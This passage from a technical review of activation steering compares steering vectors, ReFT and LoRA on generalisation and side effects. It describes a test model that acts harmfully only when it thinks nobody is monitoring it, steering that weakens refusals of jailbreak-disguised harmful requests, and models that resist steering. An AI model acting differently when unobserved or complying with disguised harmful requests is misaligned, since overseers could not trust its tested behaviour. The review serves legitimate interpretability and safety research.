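| 250 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Braun's measurements fit this pattern. Vectors computed from 5 to 30 questions varied widely. For most datasets, a vector computed from 100 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one computed from 500 questions, and with 150 questions the similarity was above 0.95.

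A large training set doesn't guarantee a reliable vector. The vector in *Beyond Owls* that failed on integers written as words had about 23 training examples for each number, so sampling variance is unlikely to explain the failure.

A developer can test whether a steering vector's errors come mainly from limited training data by building two vectors from separate halves of the data and applying both to the same new inputs. More data should help if the two vectors push different inputs the wrong way, but probably won't if they push the same ones the wrong way. In that case, the developer needs different training prompts or a method whose change depends on the input.

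### Vectors optimized on a single example

Developers can also optimize a steering vector to produce a chosen response to a single prompt. This is a hard test of the claim that methods with few free values work well with small samples, because a steering vector has thousands of values and many different vectors would produce the chosen response. Developers can't tell from that one prompt which of these vectors would also work on other prompts.

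The post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes several experiments that test such vectors on new prompts. One used a model from Poser, a set of models for testing whether researchers can detect fake good behavior. This model chooses a harmful action only if the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring it. The researchers optimized each vector on a single prompt where the model behaved well. Adding the best vector made the model choose the harmful action on 93% of the test prompts where it normally behaved well. Subtracting the vector made it choose the harmless action on 83% of the test prompts where it normally behaved badly.

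Poser had tested CAA using only prompts where the model behaved well. Both adding and subtracting the resulting vector caused harmful choices. A vector optimized on a single example therefore did better here than one averaged over many examples, none of which showed the bad behavior.

How well a vector worked depended heavily on its training prompt. The 93% and 83% figures are for the vector that did best on the test prompts, so they overstate what a developer should expect from an arbitrary training prompt. Among the longer vectors, however, the median one also worked well. In experiments on refusal, some vectors transferred to most new prompts and others to only a few.

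A third experiment partly succeeded. When researchers place a false statement in Gemma 2 2B's answer, the model often corrects itself with phrases such as "Just kidding!" Steering removed these phrases from all of its responses, but the model still went on to give the correct information, now without any warning that it was contradicting itself.

Statistical theory predicts large differences between training prompts when each vector is trained on a single example. It is more surprising that any of the vectors transferred. This may be partly because a single example carries more information about the right direction than one would expect from the parameter count. By the formula above, the difference vector from one question has an expected cosine of 0.25 to 0.50 with the average direction, far above the 0.016 typical of unrelated directions. This comparison is only a rough guide, because optimized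 vectors are not simple differences.

The post suggests checking candidate vectors on a few validation prompts, which seemed to work for refusal in Llama 3.1 8B. A developer who does this uses more than one example in total. The experiments also didn't train an adapter on the same single prompts, so they can't show whether having fewer trainable parameters helped.

### New instructions and new topics

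Tan and colleagues tested their vectors on new prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. For example, to test a vector for the belief that no humans are watching, they told the model that it believed humans were watching. Behaviors that were easy to steer under the original prompts mostly stayed easy to steer under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5. The average effect was smaller under the new prompts, especially for Qwen.

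The vectors also tended to transfer less well to new instructions that changed the unsteered model's behavior more, although this correlation was weak. This is a drawback for developers, who often want to steer a model toward something it doesn't normally do.

These tests changed the instructions but kept the same kinds of question. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) also changed the topic. Raj used CAA on seven behaviors in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with separate data for choosing settings and testing them. Raj first chose the layer where steering worked best on validation questions, then the strength at that layer that most increased the behavior while keeping losses on three benchmarks of knowledge and common sense within a set limit. Both settings then stayed fixed.

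The effect of steering was almost as large on new questions of the same kind. Steering changed the average probability of the answer showing the behavior by 12.5 percentage points on the validation questions and 12.4 on the test questions. Random vectors of the same length and vectors from training pairs with shuffled labels had almost no effect on average.

The results on new topics were weaker. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either language-technology research or politics, and tested them on the other topic. The average effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 conditions (four models, two topics and two steering directions), and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in nine. Raj had chosen the layers and strengths using questions from both topics, so the test topics were not entirely new to the procedure.

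Nine conditions had a clear effect on the original topic, and their median effect on the new topic was 46.5% as large. The median hides a wide range. One vector for Mistral 7B had a clear effect in the wrong direction on the new topic, while two vectors for other models had more than twice their original effect. These are the results for making Llama 3.1 8B less sycophantic, in percentage points:

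| Source of the vector | Effect on research questions | Effect on political questions |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions | 26.4 | 7.0 |
| Political questions | 8.5 | 3.2 |

The research vector's effect was almost three-quarters smaller on political questions than on research questions, but it still moved the political questions about twice as much as the political vector did. The drop therefore partly reflects how hard the political questions were to shift, not just poor transfer. Tan and colleagues account for this difficulty by comparing a transferred vector with one built for the new setting. By that measure, the research vector transferred better than the political vector, which had only about a third of the research vector's effect on research questions.

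Raj also tested hallucination vectors, unchanged, on 150 TruthfulQA questions. Seven of the eight conditions moved in the intended direction, all of them clearly, by 3.5 to 9.2 points. The exception was an attempt to reduce hallucination in Qwen2.5 7B.

All of these figures are averages over questions. A condition with the intended sign may still include many inputs that moved the wrong way.

### Free text and capability limits

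Good results on multiple-choice questions didn't always carry over to written answers. Raj had a language model rate free-text responses from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed each behavior, using 24 prompts per behavior:

| Behavior | Steered away from it | No steering | Steered toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

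Sycophancy was the only behavior that steering both increased and decreased as intended. Steering also made Llama 3.1 8B fail to finish some answers, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens. This happened on seven of 24 prompts when Raj steered the model away from refusal and on five of 24 when he steered it toward hallucination.

The strength of a vector is also limited by how much general ability a developer is willing to lose. Raj calls the largest gain in behavior available at each permitted loss the "behavior-capability frontier". With four models, seven behaviors and two directions, there were 56 conditions:

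| Permitted loss in accuracy | Conditions where some steering was allowed | Conditions that passed on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

To pass, a vector had to change behavior clearly on new questions and stay within the loss limit on new benchmark questions. At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 vectors still changed behavior, so nearly all the vectors that failed did so because they exceeded the loss limit.

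Some of those failures may reflect statistical uncertainty rather than real damage, because Raj required the whole 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, correcting as many answers as it spoils. Accuracy is unchanged, but the interval still extends about 1.1 points below zero, so the vector fails.

Staying within the limit on the three benchmarks didn't protect other abilities. At the 3-point setting, accuracy on the GSM8K math problems fell by an average of 10 points. With only 64 problems, though, the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 conditions. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the text, increased by an average of 6.6%, and stronger steering generally caused larger increases.

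## What else does a steering vector change?

A steering vector usually changes more than its target behavior. It shifts the activations for every input, including inputs where the model already behaved as intended. It also affects other behaviors whose directions overlap with the target's. Some of these side effects appear only on inputs a developer might not think to test.

### Overlapping directions

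Suppose a model represents politeness along a direction u and agreement with the user along a direction v. Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.5. A developer who wants a politer model adds 4u to the activation. This raises its coordinate along u by 4 and its coordinate along v by

v · 4u = 4 × 0.5 = 2

The steered model may therefore also agree with users more often. The developer can avoid this by steering along u − 0.5v, which is at right angles to v. To raise politeness by 4, the new vector needs a length of 4.6 instead of 4. If the cosine were 0.9, it would need a length of 9.2, and stronger steering tends to do more damage elsewhere. The correction also protects only the behaviors the developer has measured.

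In real models, the cosine is a poor guide to side effects. Raj steered each of seven behaviors in turn and measured the effect on the other six, at seven depths in four models. Over the 1,176 measurements, the rank correlation between the cosine and the change in the other behavior was 0.29. The rank correlation between their absolute values was 0.04. A developer can therefore use the cosine to weakly predict which way another behavior will move, but it is almost no help in predicting how far.

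Steering one trait can also change a second trait even when steering the second doesn't change the first. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it wrote summaries. Steering toward toxicity made the summaries more negative, but steering sentiment did not noticeably change their toxicity. This difference can't be explained by the cosine between the two vectors, which is the same whichever one the developer adds.

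Other side effects are hard to anticipate. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models on refusal, bias and hallucination, then measured the effects on other areas of safety. Depending on the model, steering against hallucination shifted political views anywhere from 25% rightward to 28% leftward.

### Three kinds of specificity

A steering method is specific if it changes only the target behavior. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of specificity:

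- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that it keeps behaviors closely related to the target.
- Robust specificity means that it keeps those related behaviors when the inputs change.

Goyal and Daumé mainly tested reducing needless refusals, such as a model declining to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The related behavior they wanted to preserve was refusing harmful requests. To change the inputs, they took harmful requests and added text meant to get past a model's safeguards.

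Goyal and Daumé tested five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 256 training examples. Four methods add a vector, which comes from a difference in means, a linear probe, direct optimization or a rank-1 form of ReFT. For these four methods, they included refused harmful requests in the training examples to protect proper refusals. The fifth method, partial orthogonalization, takes the direction for needless refusal, reduces its overlap with the direction for proper refusal, and removes the resulting direction from the model's activations.

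The table gives averages over the four models for two of the methods. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | No steering | Change with difference in means | Change with partial orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests answered, same source as training | 0.75 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| Harmless requests answered, new source | 0.49 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Safety on plain harmful requests | 0.93 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
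| Safety on disguised harmful requests | 0.67 | −0.19 | −0.14 |

Only robust specificity failed consistently, with safety on disguised requests falling for every combination of model and method. Safety on plain harmful requests mostly held steady but fell by 7 to 10 points in a few cases. General abilities also held steady, except that the directly optimized vector lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 29 points. A developer who tested only general abilities and plain harmful requests would have approved most of these vectors.

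On all four models, partial orthogonalization lost less safety on disguised requests than the difference in means did, so reducing the overlap helped. But Goyal and Daumé had measured that overlap on plain requests. When they plotted the activations, disguised harmful requests lay close to harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests also makes it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones.

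A second test produced the same pattern. Goyal and Daumé steered models to trust a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The steering worked, and accuracy without any text changed little. But accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points when the text was related to the question but didn't answer it. For example, the question might ask who won a basketball championship in 1994 while the text named the 1996 winner. The steered models had become more likely to rely on the text whether or not it was relevant.

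Developers could add disguised requests to their tuning data, but Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not protect against new kinds of disguise.

### Losses in accuracy

Steering can also make a model much worse at unrelated tasks. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. Auto Steer uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into separate features, to find the features that distinguish text with a requested style from text without it. It then sets those features to new values. Sprejer and colleagues requested 14 styles, such as humorous or concise, while two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions. A language model scored the answers out of 5 for coherence and for how well they showed the style.

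| Method | 8B: accuracy | 8B: coherence | 8B: style | 70B: accuracy | 70B: coherence | 70B: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 4.6 | 2.8 | 86% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Prompting | 66% | 4.6 | 3.0 | 87% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Auto Steer | 46% | 2.2 | 3.3 | 73% | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Both | 53% | 2.5 | 3.9 | 79% | 4.4 | 3.3 |

The loss depended heavily on the style. With Auto Steer, the 8B model's accuracy was 61% for the concise style but only 25% for the educational one, no better than guessing among four options. Some of the loss comes from answers in the wrong format, which Sprejer and colleagues marked as incorrect. The results also come from one tool that selects its settings automatically, so they don't show how much a gentler intervention would reduce accuracy.

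Two models of similar size can lose very different amounts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, used difference-in-means vectors to reduce four kinds of cognitive bias, such as estimates that drift toward an irrelevant number in the question. They then measured the average change over 25 benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B lost less than one point. Qwen2.5 72B lost:

| Bias | Loss in points | Layer | Steering strength |
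|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment (such as anchoring) | 19.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Information processing (such as order effects) | 10.8 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Social (stereotypes) | 0.3 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Response (such as picking the first option) | 1.1 | 10 | 0.3 |

The two large losses occurred when Huang and colleagues steered at the first layer with the greatest strength they tried. For Llama, the best settings were at layers 10 and 15. The gap between the models therefore reflects the layer and strength the researchers had to use, as well as any difference in how well the models tolerate steering.

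These vectors were also probably not specific to bias. Random directions reduced the bias scores almost as much as the learned ones, which did better by only 1.6%. A vector for one kind of bias also worked about as well on the others. Raj's random vectors, by contrast, had almost no effect on the target behaviors. Developers can check with little extra work whether they need a learned vector by comparing it with random ones of the same length.

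### Invented facts and repetition

Multiple-choice scores can miss damage to longer answers. Braun and colleagues had 13 steered models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families summarize chats, news articles and scientific papers. They built each vector from 100 pairs of short texts and varied its strength from −5 to 5.

Moderate steering changed the topic, sentiment and reading level of the summaries as intended. Above a strength of about 2, the summaries included invented facts that fitted the target, such as happy events that the article didn't mention. This happened more with sentiment than with reading level. At still higher strengths, the summaries broke down into repeated words associated with the target.

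Toxicity was the hardest target. Llama 8B produced toxic text only at strengths of 2 or more, where the writing had already deteriorated badly. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training.

Prompting had almost no effect on quality, but it gave weaker control than steering in small models and about equal control in large ones. Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best balance between control and quality. In Gemma 12B, for example, a steering strength of 0.5 with a prompt changed the sentiment about as much as a strength of 1.5 without one.

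### Are larger models harder to steer?

The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that as models improve, the range of usable steering strengths will shrink until no strength works. The model recovers and carries on as before if the vector is too weak, and its output becomes incoherent if the vector is too strong. Losing steering would matter for safety testing, because some developers use it to stop models from treating a test as a test.

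The post describes an attempt to make Gemma 3 models of different sizes wrongly answer "owl" to the question "What type of bird is a caracara?" (It is a falcon.) The steering vector was the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in an otherwise identical sentence. Five short programming problems measured the damage to other abilities. Smaller models could be steered to answer "owl", but the largest became incoherent before giving that answer. Two more questions, tested only on the three smaller models, also showed a narrower range of usable steering strengths in larger models.

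This is weak evidence for a general trend. Each vector came from a single pair of words, and every test was an attempt to override a well-known fact. The author suspects that steering toward false facts is unusually hard, and that larger models store facts more redundantly. A model's guess about whether it is being tested may be easier to change. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviors, including personality traits and writing styles, and found that steering success varied widely by type of behavior.

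Evidence from other behaviors is mixed. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), the effect of steering on refusal shrank as model size increased, across the three models tested. But Braun and colleagues found that larger models responded better to steering on summaries and lost less quality. Auto Steer also did less damage to the 70B Llama than to the 8B. These studies cover more models and behaviors than the caracara experiment, so the claim looks too broad, though it may hold for well-known facts.

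Larger models may still recover from steering more often. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models everyday questions while steering them toward unrelated topics. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes interrupted itself with a phrase such as "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question. This improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, compared with less than 1% for the other four models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained such a restart.

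Only one model showed substantial recovery, so McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether size, architecture or training explains it. Their measure also misses recovery that a model doesn't state in its output. Recovery could become more common if developers encourage it. When the prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the rate rose to 14.8%.

### Steering only when needed

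An obvious remedy for unnecessary changes is to add the vector only when a probe detects a need for it. The edit becomes

h + g(h)αv

where g(h) is 1 if the probe's score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The probe roughly doubles the number of values to fit. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a system that goes a step further. A classifier first checks whether a prompt is about shutdown. If steering is needed, the system tries up to five strengths and uses the smallest that changes the response enough.

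*GAPS* (2026) adds a separate gate for each entry of the activation. It shifts an entry only if its current value is more typical of the unwanted behavior than of the wanted one. This avoids needless changes within an activation, but the developer has to estimate the distribution of values for thousands of entries.

A gate is only as reliable as its probe. Suppose that 10% of inputs need steering, and that the probe fires on 90% of those and on 5% of the rest. The system then steers 13.5% of all inputs, and a third of those didn't need it. If a change in the data raises the false alarm rate to 30%, the system steers 36% of inputs, and three-quarters of those didn't need it. A gate might not have prevented the failure on disguised requests either, because a probe, like the steering vector, could fail to distinguish them from harmless ones.

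Braun and colleagues tested a simple gate that stops steering whenever the activation is already further toward the target than the average positive training example. The gate reduced the damage to quality but also weakened control on all three kinds of document, which differed from the short training texts. They didn't test whether lowering the steering strength would have given the same balance between quality and control.

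In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) test more broadly whether extra capacity helps on new data. They trained methods to make Gemma 2 2B express given concepts, chose each method's strength on English prompts, and then tested the methods on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows how much each method raised the concept score and lowered the relevance of the answers, both on scales from 0 to 2. The last column gives the share of the overall gain that remained in the other languages, where the overall gain also takes fluency into account.

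| Method | Concept gain: English | Concept gain: other | Relevance loss: English | Relevance loss: other | Overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |
| Optimized vector | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 57% |
| Gated vector, one layer | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 82% |
| Gated vectors, all layers | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
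| LoReFT | 1.21 | 1.09 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 79% |

The difference-in-means vector still expressed the concept in other languages, but it did more than twice as much damage to relevance. The best comparison for judging the gate is between the optimized vector and the single-layer gated vector. They did similar damage in English, but only the optimized vector did more in other languages. This may be partly because the gated vector also had less effect on the concept in those languages, and because the two methods are trained differently.

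LoReFT, which confines its edit to a small subspace, also kept more of its gain than the fixed vectors did. But more capacity didn't always help. FLAS, which uses a neural network to generate the edit from a description of the concept, kept only 43% of its gain, the least of the 13 methods compared.

None of the steering methods balanced effect and side effects as well as prompting did. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, Yang and colleagues found that applying the gated vectors at all layers made the model express concepts more strongly than prompting did, but harmed its other abilities more.

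## How do steering vectors compare with representation fine-tuning and LoRA on new data?

No method consistently does best on new data. When researchers train steering vectors and LoRA with the same objective, the two often score about equally on new prompts similar to the training prompts. Few studies test data that differs more from the training data. In most of those studies, fixed vectors did no better than methods with more trained parameters, and sometimes they did clearly worse.

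### The dispute over sycophancy in Llama 2

"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" claimed that a steering vector for sycophancy generalized better than fine-tuning. The researchers built the vector from multiple-choice questions, then used the same questions to fine-tune one model to pick the letter of the sycophantic answer and another to pick the other letter. To keep the comparison even, they fine-tuned only layer 15, where they also added the vector. On new multiple-choice questions, the fine-tuned models picked the kind of answer they were trained to give more than 95% of the time.

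For the main test, the researchers removed the answer choices. The models wrote free-text replies to questions such as whether it is a good idea to pretend to like a friend's dress, and Claude 2 judged whether each reply was sycophantic. These are the shares of sycophantic replies:

| Fine-tuning | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
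| None | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Away from sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

The steering vector increased sycophancy by 14 percentage points, while fine-tuning increased it by 4.5. Using both increased it by 24.5 points, more than the sum of the separate effects.

Developers usually want less sycophancy, though, and the test could hardly distinguish the methods at reducing it. Critics pointed out that fine-tuning alone had nearly eliminated sycophancy, and that also subtracting the vector had no measurable benefit. The researchers replied that both methods had reached about zero, which left no room for a combined effect to show. They offered to repeat the test on harder questions. The exchange left open which method reduces sycophancy more when it is harder to remove.

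The experiment also provides little evidence about capacity. As the researchers noted, fine-tuning could have reproduced the vector exactly by changing a bias term (a constant that the layer adds to its output), but training led to a different solution.

One possible reason for the gap is that fine-tuning learns little from questions the model already answers as desired. If the model gives the desired letter a probability of p, the gradient on that letter's score is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.2 when p is 0.8 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. CAA compares the activations for both answers and weights every question equally, whichever answer the model prefers. One commenter suggested weighting the fine-tuning examples to match, so that an answer with a probability of 0.2 would count four times as much as one with 0.8. If this closed the gap, the vector's advantage would come from how the researchers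 trained the two methods rather than from its smaller number of parameters.

### AXBENCH

AXBENCH, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, compared many more methods on 500 concepts for each layer tested. For each concept, they used 72 responses that expressed it and 72 that did not. Each steered response gets three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expresses the concept, how relevant it is to the instruction and how fluent it is. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

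The results in the table are averages over two layers of each Gemma 2 model. Rank-1 ReFT is the vector that Wu and colleagues trained jointly for detection and steering.

| Method | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model | Detection AUROC, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.68 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
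| Rank-1 ReFT | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.942 |

LoReFT matched prompting on the smaller model, but prompting improved far more than LoReFT on the larger one. The steering vectors ranked last at steering, even though Wu and colleagues tuned the vectors' strength for each concept and the three fine-tuning methods had no adjustable strength.

In detection, the difference in means, the linear probe and rank-1 ReFT did about equally well. But a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so good results on this test don't show that a detector would recognize a concept in unfamiliar wording. Detection also became much harder when only about 1% of the texts contained the concept. The F1 score of the difference in means, which reflects both missed detections and false alarms, fell from about 0.92 to between 0.71 and 0.79, depending on the layer.

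AXBENCH mainly measures performance on held-out prompts. The test instructions came from AlpacaEval, a general collection of chatbot requests. The training instructions came from other sources but were also ordinary requests. The difference between training and test instructions was larger for programming or mathematics concepts, because their positive training examples all answered programming or mathematics requests.

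### Better training narrows the gap

Later work on the same benchmark shows how much the training objective matters. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors, LoReFT and LoRA with an objective called RePS. Standard training makes a response that expresses the concept more likely. RePS compares it with an ordinary response to the same instruction, by maximizing

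β × (average log-probability of the steered response) − (average log-probability of the ordinary response)

The averages are per token, and β is larger when the original model assigns the steered response a low probability. Training uses randomly chosen steering strengths. It also teaches the model to assign a higher probability to the ordinary response than to the steered one when the intervention is reversed.

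On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS improved on standard training for all three types of intervention and substantially narrowed the gap with prompting. In suppressing concepts, it matched standard training on the Gemma 2 models and outperformed it on the larger Gemma 3 models. The trained interventions withstood jailbreak prompts, which are designed to override a model's instructions, while prompt-based suppression often failed.

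Xu and colleagues compared vectors and weight changes under the same objectives, using ten AXBENCH concepts. They applied LoRA to one matrix in one layer and, separately, trained every weight in that matrix. These are the steering scores:

| Method | Gemma 2 9B, standard training | Gemma 2 9B, RePS | Qwen 2.5 7B, standard training | Qwen 2.5 7B, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight in the matrix | 1.45 | 1.64 | 1.13 | 1.42 |
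| LoRA | 1.52 | 1.65 | 1.32 | 1.40 |
| Optimized vector | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.64 |

LoRA scored slightly higher than the vector on Gemma but lower on Qwen. The difference in means, which needs no training, scored only 1.06 on Gemma and 1.00 on Qwen. These scores are not comparable with the original AXBENCH results, because the test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts. With only eight test prompts per concept, small differences could be due to chance.

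A larger comparison had a similar result. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a shift adapter, which shifts activations by a learned amount, and a rank-8 LoRA for each of 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B. The shift adapter scored 0.867 and LoRA scored 0.914. The difference was small, but its confidence interval (0.021 to 0.072) excluded zero. In January 2025, the best vector and LoRA had scored 0.57 and 0.64 on a model of this size, so better training has improved both methods by far more than the difference between them.

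### Differences between paired fine-tunes

A developer can also steer a model by changing its weights in a chosen direction. Contrastive weight steering fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behavior and another to show the opposite, then subtracts the second copy's weights from the first's. Adding a multiple of this difference to the model's weights strengthens the behavior, and subtracting it weakens the behavior.

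The subtraction removes changes that both copies share. Suppose the first fine-tune changes the weights by s + b and the second by s − b, where s reflects the style of the training texts and b the behavior. Their difference is 2b. In practice the two fine-tunes won't fit this pattern exactly, but much of the shared change should still cancel.

The method's developers used LoRA for both fine-tunes. A system prompt told a model to show the trait or its opposite while answering simple questions, and the developers then trained on the answers without that prompt. They compared the resulting weight difference with a steering vector on data of several other kinds:

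- On sycophancy questions further from the training data than those in earlier evaluations, the vector had surprisingly little effect. The weight difference worked better, especially at changing the content of answers and not just their tone.
- For "evil" behavior, the vector carried over less well to multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions. When the model reasoned in writing first, the vector also caused more contradictions between the reasoning and the final answer.
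- In a test of refusal, the developers had trained a model never to refuse math word problems. They then tried to restore its refusals using only a narrow set of extremely harmful requests. On harmful questions written as math problems, the weight difference worked and the vector did not.

In the refusal test, mixing the harmful requests and refusals into the fine-tuning data also generalized surprisingly far, so developers who can still change the training data may not need weight steering.

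These results count against the idea that the method with fewer parameters transfers better. But the developers tested only one kind of activation steering, and a vector trained with a better objective might have done better. They also measured side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests.

### Facts and cultural choices across languages

A language model may name one nationality for a dual citizen when someone asks in English and the other when someone asks in Bulgarian. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Manev compared three methods:

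- a prompt telling the model to take the perspective of a person from the relevant language group
- a CAA vector built from pairs of answers, one that the model preferred in English and one that it preferred in the other language
- a LoRA adapter trained on the same pairs to prefer the second answer.

Manev first tested the methods on new questions of the same factual kind, then on 50 everyday scenarios per language. Each scenario was in English and offered one choice typical of the target culture and one typical of English-speaking countries. The table also includes a second adapter, which Manev trained on the scenarios and tested on the facts. The distance is 0 when the English answers match the target-language answers perfectly and 1 when they have nothing in common. It is averaged over the three languages and three dataset versions.

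| Method | Distance on facts | Target-culture choices in scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.60 | 32.7% |
| Prompt | 0.53 | 86.0% |
| CAA vector | 0.53 | 33.3% |
| Adapter trained on facts | 0.53 | 32.7% |
| Adapter trained on scenarios | 0.55 | – |

All three methods did equally well on facts, but only prompting had any real effect on the scenarios. The prompt specified the perspective the model should take, an instruction that applies equally to questions about manners and nationality. The vector and the first adapter were trained on only a small set of factual preferences, so they may have failed on the scenarios more because of the training data than the number of parameters.

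The second adapter's results support this explanation. It achieved about three-quarters of the first adapter's average improvement on facts without training on any of them, although most of its individual gains were not statistically significant. Manev didn't build a vector from the scenarios, so the study doesn't show whether one would have transferred as well.

The vector also did the most damage to answers about ordinary facts that needed no correction. One Spanish vector made these answers worse for 234 subjects and better for 58. The adapters changed them least, even though they have far more trained parameters.

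### Is the effect of a vector more predictable?

Xu and colleagues also asked how well a developer can predict the effect of changing an intervention's strength. For each question, they measured the log-odds that the model prefers an answer with the target trait to one without it. They described how these log-odds vary with the strength m using the curve

(αm + β) × D(m) + c

Here α is how hard the intervention pushes toward the trait, β is the model's initial preference, and c is a constant. D(m) falls toward zero as strong steering moves the activations away from their usual range.

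Xu and colleagues fitted this curve to the training data and used it, unchanged, to predict results on test data. They measured accuracy with

R² = 1 − (squared prediction errors) / (squared deviations from the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1. A negative score means that always guessing the average would have been better. These are the average scores over a psychopathy questionnaire, a power-seeking dataset and the ten AXBENCH concepts:

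| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Optimized vector, standard training | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Optimized vector, RePS | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| LoRA, standard training | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Every weight in one matrix, standard training | −0.81 | −3.79 |
| Every weight in one matrix, RePS | 0.27 | −0.63 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that steering vectors predict well in most settings, while LoRA and full-matrix changes vary more and occasionally fail. Because LoRA's change depends on the input, a curve fitted to one set of inputs may not fit another.

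The advantage over LoRA is less general than it appears from the averages. With the same model, dataset and objective, LoRA's curve predicted better than the optimized vector's in seven of 12 comparisons. LoRA's low averages come from AXBENCH, where three of its four scores were negative. The difference in means also had a negative score, −0.14 for psychopathy on Gemma.

A steering method's effect can be predictable but weak. On Qwen, the curve for the difference in means predicted the psychopathy results with an R² of 0.86, but steering raised the share of answers showing the trait only from 50% to 55%. On AXBENCH with the same model, LoRA with standard training had an R² of −0.40 but steered better than the difference in means, scoring 1.32 against 1.00. Predictability helps a developer choose a steering strength in advance, but it doesn't show that the method will work. The test data came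 from the same datasets as the training data, so this wasn't a test of a large shift.

### Representation fine-tuning and LoRA

Few researchers have compared ReFT with LoRA on shifted data. The original *ReFT* paper compared LoReFT, a form of ReFT, with LoRA on standard benchmarks. LoReFT did better on eight tests of commonsense reasoning, even when both methods made the same number of passes through the training data. LoRA did better on arithmetic, where its average accuracy was 46.9% against LoReFT's 42.6% on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and 51.1% against 49.6% on a 13-billion-parameter one. LoReFT trained about 27 times fewer parameters than LoRA on both models.

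LoReFT's weaker arithmetic may result from editing only the activations of the prompt. The effect of these edits may fade as the model writes a long solution, whereas LoRA's changed weights affect every token.

*From Weights to Activations* (2026), a survey of adaptation methods, rates representation fine-tuning (ReFT) positively for generalization, based on the original ReFT paper's good results across many kinds of task. Those results show that ReFT can learn varied tasks, but not that a ReFT edit trained on one kind of data keeps working on another.

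The multilingual tests by Yang and colleagues are more relevant. There, LoReFT kept more of its gain outside English than the fixed vectors did. Yang and colleagues calculated the share kept as

average improvement in the other languages / improvement in English

The ratio uses each method's improvement over the unsteered model in the same language, so it doesn't penalize a method because the model writes worse Korean than English. A method with a small improvement in English can still get a high ratio, so developers should read the ratio alongside the size of the improvement. Responses steered with LoReFT also expressed the concept more strongly than those steered with either vector.

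### Does a lower LoRA rank generalize better?

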